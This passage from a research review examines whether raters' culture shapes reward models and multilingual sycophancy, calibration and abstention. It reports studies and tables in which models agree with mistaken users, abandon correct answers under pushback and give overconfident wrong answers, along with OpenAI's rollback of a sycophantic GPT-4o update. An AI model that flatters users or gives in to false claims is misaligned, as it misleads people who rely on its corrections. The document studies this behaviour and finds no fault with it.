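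This evidence is weak because the chat model had only half a billion parameters, there were few training pairs, and the United States and Britain may be too similar for a comparison to reveal much. The forum where the students posted their write-up also rejected it. Oh and colleagues offer better evidence that training on a country's ratings can change a reward model, but the students asked the more useful question of whether each model fits its own country best.

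### Whose opinions reward models match

We might expect reward models trained on different people's ratings to score opinions differently. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) tested seven open reward models from five projects. For each question in a set of American opinion surveys, Elle converted each model's scores for the possible answers into percentages and compared them with the answers of 60 demographic groups.

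How closely a reward model matched people overall depended mainly on which model it was. But the models tended to match the same groups best, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. They most closely matched people from the American South and people with less formal education.

Elle did not trace the reward models' opinions back to the raters, so the results don't show that Southerners trained them. The resemblance may have a simpler explanation. If a reward model gives similar scores to every option, its percentages will be nearly even, and it will look most like whichever groups disagree most among themselves, even if its scores reflect no particular opinion.

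Another of Elle's tests comes closer to measuring abstention. It asks questions such as which of two people planted a bomb, and sometimes the right answer is "unknown" because there isn't enough information to tell. One model, Beaver, never gave "unknown" its highest score, whereas a small OpenAssistant model tended to choose it. Another OpenAssistant model leaned towards stereotyped guesses, so reward models from a single project can differ widely on this test, as they do on the hedge penalty.

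Describing a group to a reward model does not replace training it on that group's ratings. Elle tested three kinds of prompt that asked models to take a particular group's point of view. The prompts had small effects, and most models matched the target group better without them.

Detailed descriptions of individual users work better. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested two reward models and four chat models acting as judges. Each had to pick the answer that fitted a user's values and preferred style, including whether the user liked confident or unconfident language. The best model was about 75% accurate when given the user's full profile, while judges given only the relevant details exceeded 99%.

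Only GPT-4.1-Mini is named in the detailed results as preferring confident language without a profile, but according to the discussion, five of the six models leaned towards verbose and confident answers. When an answer in the user's preferred style conflicted with the user's values, the models chose style over values by an average of 33 percentage points. The questions were about topics such as religion and family, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models would also choose style over factual accuracy.

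### When a local reward model favours an error

None of these studies measures hedging and correctness together. Verhoeven and colleagues label hedges but not errors. Ghate and colleagues vary confidence on questions that have no right answer. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests correctness with culturally inaccurate answers in ten languages, but doesn't vary how sure the answers sound.

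This gap matters because researchers often judge a country-specific reward model by how well it predicts local raters' choices. If 53% of a country's raters prefer the confident wrong answer, as in the averse pool when 15% notice the error, a reward model that always scores the right answer higher will predict 47% of their choices. One that always scores the wrong answer higher will predict 53%, which would look like a six-point improvement, larger than the best average gain that Oh and colleagues achieved.

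Filtering could make this worse, because it keeps only the comparisons where a country's raters disagree with the global model. Suppose the raters choose the confident wrong answer 30% of the time, and the global model independently picks the right answer 80% of the time. The model is right and the rater wrong in 24% of all comparisons, and the reverse is true in 14%. The rater therefore prefers the wrong answer in 63% of the remaining pairs, up from 30% before filtering, so much of what looks distinctive about the country would be its raters' mistakes.

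Weighting offers some protection, since a rater's error counts for less if the global model strongly prefers the right answer. But when the global model is wrong, weighting discounts local raters' corrections. If the global model scores a confident error two points above a hedged right answer, a local rater's choice of the right answer counts only 14% as much as an ordinary choice. Fein and colleagues' results suggest that this would be common, because good reward models often score confident wrong answers above hedged right ones.

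An example from Oh and colleagues shows how hard it can be to tell a cultural preference from a judgement about facts. A South African participant asked how many countries use the death penalty and gave 85 out of 100 to an answer that stated a figure of 53 and cited Amnesty. The participant gave 30 to an answer that began by saying it was hard to give a precise number, which was the one the global model preferred. The participant had rewarded either a useful fact or a confident error, depending on whether the figure was right. Either way, the method would treat the choice as a distinctive South African preference and give it about a third of the usual weight.

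Oh and colleagues also say that giving some pairs less weight keeps the model from becoming overly cautious. In one of those pairs, a Canadian preferred a reply that declined to judge whether Nietzsche was wrong. That is a matter of opinion, but the same weighting would apply to a hedge about a fact. If people in some country really valued admissions of doubt more highly than the global model scores them, the method would partly remove that preference.

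Local raters can also recognise errors that outsiders miss, which is a strong argument for using them. *CARE* (Guo, Naous and colleagues, 2025) tested chat models trained directly on native speakers' ratings of answers to questions about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture. On a ten-point scale, the average score of Google's Gemma 2 rose from 6.5 to 6.9 for Chinese questions, from 5.3 to 5.8 for Arab ones and from 5.1 to 5.3 for Japanese ones. The local ratings worked better than general preference datasets that were 3 to 17 times as large.

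Those general datasets also had different questions, so we can't attribute all the gains to who the raters were. The main group of local annotators had only two Chinese, two Arab and five Japanese members, and a model trained on two people's ratings may learn their personal tastes along with their culture. But the results make it plausible that local knowledge can reach a chat model through ratings.

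Local knowledge could outweigh a stronger dislike of hedges. Suppose that 40% of Kenyan raters notice an error in the earlier example about Kenyan land law, but only 5% of foreign raters do. The Kenyans have the averse pool's penalty for hedging (h = 0.4), the foreigners have the easygoing pool's (h = 0.1), and correctness is worth two points to both. The confident wrong answer then wins 43% of comparisons among the Kenyans and 51% among the foreigners. If 15% of each group noticed the error on a chemistry question, the figures would be 53% and 47%, and the foreign raters would produce the better reward model.

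A developer has reason to use local raters for questions about local facts and customs, but less reason to let their taste in wording decide between answers when the right answer is the same everywhere. It would also need to test each country's reward model on answers it has checked independently, because a model can agree with local raters and still reward a mistake that most of them share.

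## Whether the effect reaches calibration and sycophancy in deployed models

A mistake that local raters share can enter a reward model without reaching users, because developers also train chat models on other rewards, limit how much training can change them, and test them before release. A cultural difference among raters affects users only if its effect persists through all of these steps.

The closest evidence comes from tests of the same model in several languages. Many models agree with mistaken users more often in some languages than in others, and most are worse calibrated outside English. Some of these differences are large, but the raters' culture is one possible cause among several, and usually not the most likely.

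### A change of feedback that reached ChatGPT

OpenAI has documented one case in which feedback changed a deployed model. On 25 April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and three days later it began withdrawing the update because the model had become too eager to please. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

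OpenAI's tests did not prevent the release. Standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no pre-release test specifically for sycophancy.

The episode shows that a new source of feedback can make a model used by hundreds of millions of people noticeably more sycophantic. It is much weaker evidence about culture, because OpenAI gave more weight to users' feedback rather than replacing raters from one country with raters from another. The result fits both the view that procedure matters most and the view that people everywhere like agreement. OpenAI could have looked for a cultural effect by comparing how often users in different countries gave a thumbs-up to replies that wrongly agreed with them, but its account includes no such breakdown.

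A developer can also try to reduce sycophancy without changing its raters. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) cites documentation of a later training reward aimed directly at sycophancy. OpenAI reported that GPT-5, released in August 2025, included changes to reduce sycophancy. But in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) point out that GPT-5 remained substantially sycophantic on ELEPHANT, the test of social sycophancy by Cheng, Yu and colleagues.

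Ye and colleagues reviewed 70 papers and found that researchers use "sycophancy" for different behaviours. One test, which measures whether a model gives in when a user disputes a fact, ranked Gemini the most sycophantic of the models it covered, while another, ELEPHANT, ranked it the least. Studies of different languages also measure different behaviours, so their rates can't be compared.

### Agreement in 38 languages

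Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) made the widest comparison, in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*. They tested six open models on 33 topics, with 150 prompts per topic in each of 38 languages. Each prompt came with two prepared replies, one that agreed with the user and one that disagreed or declined, and the models wrote none of their own. The researchers calculated how probable each reply was under the model, averaged over its tokens (the pieces of words that a model reads), and counted the model as sycophantic if the agreeing reply was more probable.

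They sorted the languages by how much training text exists for each. The group with the least text is Assamese, Burmese, Khmer, Lao and Odia, which are almost absent from the usual instruction training.

| Model | 19 high-resource languages | 14 low-resource languages | 5 scarcest languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24% | 32% | 35% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26% | 43% | 45% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37% | 47% | 55% |
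| Mistral 7B | 28% | 53% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26% | 27% | 39% |
| Sarvam-M | 21% | 20% | 57% |

All six models favoured agreement most in the languages with the scarcest data. Raters' culture can hardly explain this, because speakers of Lao or Khmer probably contributed very little to the models' training. Sarvam-M's results also suggest that training data is the cause. Its developers built it for Indian languages, and 11 of the 14 low-resource languages are South Asian. It was no more sycophantic in those 14 languages than in Spanish or Chinese, but its rate of sycophancy nearly tripled in the languages with the scarcest data.

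Shah and colleagues suggest that tokenization is part of the mechanism. A tokenizer whose vocabulary covers English words well may split a Khmer word into many fragments, and they argue that what the model learned about refusing then fails to carry over. The general-purpose models were more sycophantic in languages with more tokens per word. This is a correlation, though Shah and colleagues call it causal evidence. The measure is also doubtful for Khmer, Lao and Burmese, because it counts tokens between spaces and these languages don't put spaces between words.

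The wording of the prepared replies may also distort the results. In one example, a user prefers "strict authoritarian governments" to "messy democracies". The agreeing reply repeats both phrases and the other repeats neither. A model that is weak in a language may give repeated text a high probability because it has just appeared. Some of the rise seen in low-resource languages could therefore be copying rather than agreement.

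A better model can remove large differences between languages. Palnitkar, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Safer in Translation?*, translated 500 questions containing false beliefs about cancer into five Indian languages. GPT-3.5 Turbo fully corrected 48% of the false beliefs in Hindi but only 10% in Tamil. GPT-4o fully corrected 85% in both languages.

The same study is not safe evidence that GPT-4o corrects users more often in Hindi than in English, though some have read it that way. The English score, just 6%, comes from an earlier paper that used a somewhat larger set of questions designed to trip up models in English. Translation may have made the questions less likely to do so.

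### Language, subject matter and wording

In *Extending Beacon to Hindi*, Sattigeri (2026) tried to separate language from cultural setting, because translating an English question into Hindi leaves an American situation in place. Beacon is an English test in which a model chooses between a sound answer and one that flatters the user's view. Sattigeri built 50 Hindi prompts adapted to Indian life and matched them with 50 English ones. Four open models chose the sycophantic answer 12 to 16 percentage points more often in Hindi, and the difference was statistically significant for three of them.

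One model, a version of Qwen meant for programming, was also tested on a literal Hindi translation of the English prompts. Its rate was 0% on the English prompts (0 of 50), 2% on the literal translations (1 of 50) and 16% on the culturally adapted prompts (8 of 50). The change of language added 2 percentage points, and the cultural adaptation added another 14 (95% confidence interval 4 to 26).

The subject matter seems to matter more than the language, at least in this model. Advice questions showed the largest gaps, 20 points for Qwen and 25 for Mistral, while Mistral did equally well on factual questions in both languages. But "culture" here means the situation described in the prompt, and the gaps may have causes that don't depend on who rated the model. The model's training data may have included fewer discussions of Indian family or working life, or the adapted prompts may have had more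 tempting wrong answers.

Aldahlawi, Rahman and Ahmad (2026), in *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs*, held the subject matter constant. They took 353 opinions from tweets about abortion, atheism, climate change and feminism, attributed each to "one of my friends", and asked three models for their stance. The table shows how often the models agreed.

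| Language | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 21% | 45% | 36% |
| Chinese | 8% | 18% | 43% |
| English | 3% | 18% | 11% |
| French | 12% | 18% | 43% |
| Portuguese | 6% | 10% | 2% |
| Spanish | 4% | 25% | 35% |

The researchers also counted opinions that a model endorsed in exactly one of the six languages. Most of these cases were in Arabic for GPT and Claude, but in Chinese for Gemini. If speakers of some languages liked agreement more and all three models had learned this from their raters, the languages should have ranked similarly across the models.

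Gemini's results for Spanish and Portuguese are the hardest to explain. The languages are closely related and both have plenty of training text, yet Gemini agreed 35% of the time in one and 2% in the other. GPT-4o translated the prompts, and every prompt used the same question about the model's stance. One odd translation of that question could have affected all 353 answers in a language.

A model might agree with these opinions because of its training text rather than out of sycophancy. For example, a model whose Arabic training text is more religious might endorse more of the tweets against abortion, regardless of who wrote them. As with acquiescence in surveys, one way to tell would be to check whether the model endorses both an opinion and its opposite.

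Sycophancy can also differ between varieties of one language. In *Sounding vs. Being an Expert*, Maraia, Zanzotto and Ranaldi (2026) tested open models in English and several variants of Spanish and Portuguese, varying whether the user claimed expertise and whether the user wrote in a sophisticated style. Sycophancy differed significantly between variants, and some models deferred more to the style than to the claimed expertise. Maraia and colleagues conclude that models absorb the social norms of each language. That is plausible, but a model could learn such norms from books and web pages, without any ratings by speakers of the language.

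### How models correct a mistake

A model can contradict a user so gently that the user doesn't notice. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested seven models for this, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba. The researchers turned exam questions into false statements, then posed as a student asking for search terms related to a statement or a professor asking for academic papers about it. The models objected to the false statement in 65% of their replies.

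When the models objected in Hindi, Chinese or Yoruba, most of their replies contained only indirect objections, such as calling the claim controversial. This matches the common description of these languages' cultures as more indirect. But five of the seven models also gave the most praise in Hindi, although earlier research describes compliments as more restrained in South Asia than in America. A model that had learned Indian manners from Indian raters would presumably have been restrained in its praise as well as indirect in its objections.

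The same study tested how 300 English, German and Chinese speakers responded to the models' replies. Among English and German speakers, only an explicit correction reliably reduced belief in the false statement. After an indirect correction, they rated the statement inaccurate just 29% of the time. Among Chinese speakers, only replies that first affirmed the user and then objected indirectly had a significant effect.

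This is one of the few signs that speakers of different languages respond differently to disagreement from a chatbot, but it is weak evidence because the Chinese speakers were also better educated than the others. The finding matters for ratings because people can't reward a correction they haven't noticed. If Chinese and German raters notice different kinds of correction, a reward model could learn different styles from them even if both groups value accuracy equally.

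### Giving in and not knowing

A model may agree with a mistaken user because it gives in under pressure or because it doesn't have the right answer. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (Pokharel and Agrawal, 2026) separated these causes by asking each question twice. The model first answered without pressure. Then the user objected, for example by saying that most people disagreed, but didn't suggest another answer. The test used 100 questions about common misconceptions and 100 general exam questions in each of six languages.

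The table gives the results for the misconceptions. "Gave in" is the share of initially correct answers that the model abandoned, averaged over four kinds of objection.

| Language | Qwen 2.5 7B: right at first | Qwen: gave in | GPT 5.4 mini: right at first | GPT: gave in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 70% | 64% | 79% | 26% |
| French | 61% | 46% | 80% | 24% |
| Russian | 63% | 39% | 73% | 16% |
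| Spanish | 65% | 30% | 77% | 19% |
| Chinese | 63% | 22% | 77% | 20% |
| Japanese | 60% | 10% | 76% | 23% |

Qwen gave in most in English, its strongest language, and did so on the exam questions too. If weak knowledge caused sycophancy, it should have given in most in Japanese. GPT 5.4 mini gave in much less and varied much less between languages. On the exam questions it gave in most in Japanese, abandoning 30% of its right answers, compared with 14% in Spanish.

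Weak knowledge mattered more for Llama 3.1 8B. In about 42% of its trials, the model was wrong at first and then changed its answer. Counting every change as sycophancy would mislabel what was mostly a lack of knowledge. Across the three models, 40–45% of the changes from a wrong first answer ended at the right one.

Shah and colleagues tested the same version of Qwen and found it more sycophantic in languages with less training text. The two results are compatible because all six of Pokharel and Agrawal's languages have a great deal of text, and because one paper measured whether the model abandons an answer under pressure while the other measured how much probability it gives an agreeing reply. But a developer who had read only one of the papers might misjudge which of Qwen's users face the greater risk.

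### Calibration

Most multilingual studies of calibration use the probability that a model assigns to its own answer, which users don't normally see. The usual measure is expected calibration error. Researchers group a model's answers by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. If a model's average confidence in a group of answers is 80% and 60% of them are right, the gap is 20 percentage points.

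*Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured this error in eight families of open models. The table shows results for six of them on professionally translated exam questions.

| Model | Error in English | Average error in 14 other languages |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3 | 4.6 | 23.1 |
| DeepSeek | 9.1 | 26.2 |
| Qwen3 | 12.1 | 13.7 |
| Qwen2.5 | 15.8 | 21.2 |
| Aya | 20.7 | 26.8 |
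| Olmo3 | 28.7 | 27.2 |

A large calibration error can reflect underconfidence as well as overconfidence. Outside English, LLaMA3 was underconfident, meaning its answers were right more often than its probabilities implied. Aya, whose developers focused on covering many languages, was overconfident in English and in the other languages. So a model that is worse calibrated in Hindi could be making confident mistakes more often in Hindi, or it could be assigning too low a probability to correct answers.

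Newer models, at least those built for making decisions, are more often overconfident outside English. Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, tested 25 models that other software uses to choose between options, such as whether a request is harmful or harmless. Averaged over 13 languages, accuracy was 3.5 points lower than in English, but confidence was only 1.8 points lower. In Tamil, accuracy was 7.8 points lower and confidence 5.0 points lower. If a developer sets a confidence cutoff so that 95% of accepted answers are correct in English, only 90% are correct in Tamil, which is twice the error rate.

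How researchers translate the questions affects the size of the gap between languages. Du and colleagues compared human and AI translations of the same items in 23 combinations of test and language, and the models did better on the AI version every time. On one reading test, accuracy was 94% with human translations and 98% with AI ones, compared with 99% in English. Studies that rely on AI translation may therefore make models look more consistent across languages than they are.

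The language of the confidence question also affects measured calibration. In *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) kept each answer fixed and changed only the language in which they asked the model whether the answer was true. This shifted the calibration error by up to 4 points. They also found that an unreliable automatic grader would have reduced the measured accuracy gap between English and Hindi exam questions from 20 points to 4.

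There is less evidence about wording, which is closer to what raters and users see. Yeom and colleagues cite 2023 research in which a model's answers in Hindi and Amharic were less accurate than in English but no more hedged. Rathi and colleagues likewise found more errors among GPT-4o's strongly worded answers in Mandarin than in English.

### Abstention

In *SWORD* (2026), models judged whether statements in eight languages were true or false, and some answered "Unsure". The Qwen3 models did so at similar rates in every language, even though the test was designed to expose differences in how well models reject false statements. This suggests that they are not well calibrated across languages, because a well-calibrated model would answer "Unsure" more often in languages where it makes more mistakes. All the instructions were in English, however, which may have evened out the results.

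Abstention seems to depend more on the instructions than on the language. *More Capable, Less Faithful* (2026) gave models mathematics problems in English, French and Greek, some of which had no solution. Under an ordinary prompt, most models rarely abstained, but two Qwen3 models did so about a quarter of the time and separated solvable from unsolvable problems better in Greek than in English. When told that a problem might have no solution, all the models abstained much more often. The multilingual models then identified unsolvable problems about equally often in the three languages, but they wrongly rejected more solvable ones in French and Greek than in English.

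If a sentence in the prompt can change abstention this much, the effect of a difference between raters would be hard to detect in a finished model and fairly easy to override.

### Four possible causes

The table sets out what each explanation predicts and how the findings compare.

| Explanation | Predicted pattern | Findings that fit | Findings that don't fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters' culture | Models behave as the speakers of each language prefer | Indirect corrections in Hindi, Chinese and Yoruba; differences between variants of Spanish and Portuguese | Heavy praise in Hindi; models that rank the same languages differently |
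| Thin training data | Problems grow as text gets scarcer and shrink when developers add more | High sycophancy in Lao and Khmer; Sarvam-M's results in Indian languages | Gemini's gap between Spanish and Portuguese |
| English-centred training | Habits learned in English carry over only partly | LLaMA3's good calibration in English alone; Qwen giving in most in English | Aya's overconfidence in every language |
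| Weaker knowledge | Models give in most where they make most mistakes | Llama's many changes to wrong answers; GPT-4o closing the gap between Hindi and Tamil | Qwen giving in least in Japanese |

Thin training data is the explanation with the broadest support. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues compared two generations of Qwen. The older one, trained on 29 languages, was 5.5 points worse calibrated outside English, while the newer one, trained on 119, was only 1.6 points worse. Du and colleagues found that the loss of accuracy in Tamil depended heavily on the underlying model. All eight models built on Qwen3.8 lost at least 13.6 points, while none of the other 17 lost more than 5.7. One developer had a model in each group, and the one built on Qwen3.8 lost 15 points while the other lost 3.

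English-centred training is harder to separate from scarce data, because languages with little text usually receive little of the later training too. The best evidence comes from Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, who measured language models' confidence at each of the successive layers that process text. In English, calibration improved all the way to the last layer, but in most other languages it was best a few layers earlier and then got worse. They suggest that the last layers have adapted to English at the expense of other languages. Reasoning models also tend to reason in English. In *Pushback in a Haystack*, over 98% of the visible reasoning was in English for all but one model.

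This explanation can predict either more or less sycophancy in English. A model should be least sycophantic in English if training on English ratings makes it resist false claims, and most sycophantic in English, as Qwen was, if that training makes it try to please. The second possibility is more relevant to rater pools, because a habit learned from English-speaking raters would be strongest in the language they judged.

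Weaker knowledge explains some of a model's agreement with users, but not all of it. Pokharel and Agrawal's method can remove most of the influence of weaker knowledge by counting only questions that the model first answered correctly. Most other studies don't do this, so the differences they report between languages reflect both weaker knowledge and sycophancy.

Raters' culture is the explanation with the least direct support. The best evidence for it is the indirect corrections, but a model could have learned indirectness from ordinary text. Reward models can also produce differences between languages by themselves. Zhou, Resck and colleagues found that identical answers received different scores across 23 languages.

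### Why one model in two languages can't reveal its raters

Suppose that raters in one country like agreement, and that training on their choices makes a model give in to mistaken users more often by r percentage points, in every language. The model also has a rate b for each language that depends on its training data and knowledge. Then

rate in English = b(English) + r

rate in Hindi = b(Hindi) + r

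Subtracting the English rate from the Hindi rate leaves b(Hindi) − b(English), because r cancels out. If b is 15% in English and 30% in Hindi, and r is 5 points, the model gives in 20% of the time in English and 35% in Hindi. A study would report a 15-point gap that the raters didn't cause and miss the 5 points they added in each language.

The raters' influence would affect the gap only if it differed between languages, for instance because Indian raters judged the Hindi answers and Americans judged the English ones. Even then, the gap would also reflect everything else that differs between Hindi and English. Comparing models from different countries, such as Qwen from China and Llama from the United States, doesn't isolate the raters' influence either, because the models also differ in their training text, vocabulary and training methods.

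To isolate the effect of the raters, a developer would have to train two copies of a model that differ only in who compared the answers, then test both in the same language. If the first copy gave in 35% of the time in Hindi and the second 33%, the change of raters would account for the 2-point difference. Testing both copies in English as well would show whether the effect extends beyond the language the raters worked in. Developers that already collect ratings in several countries could run this experiment without hiring new raters if those in at least two of the countries had judged the same answers.
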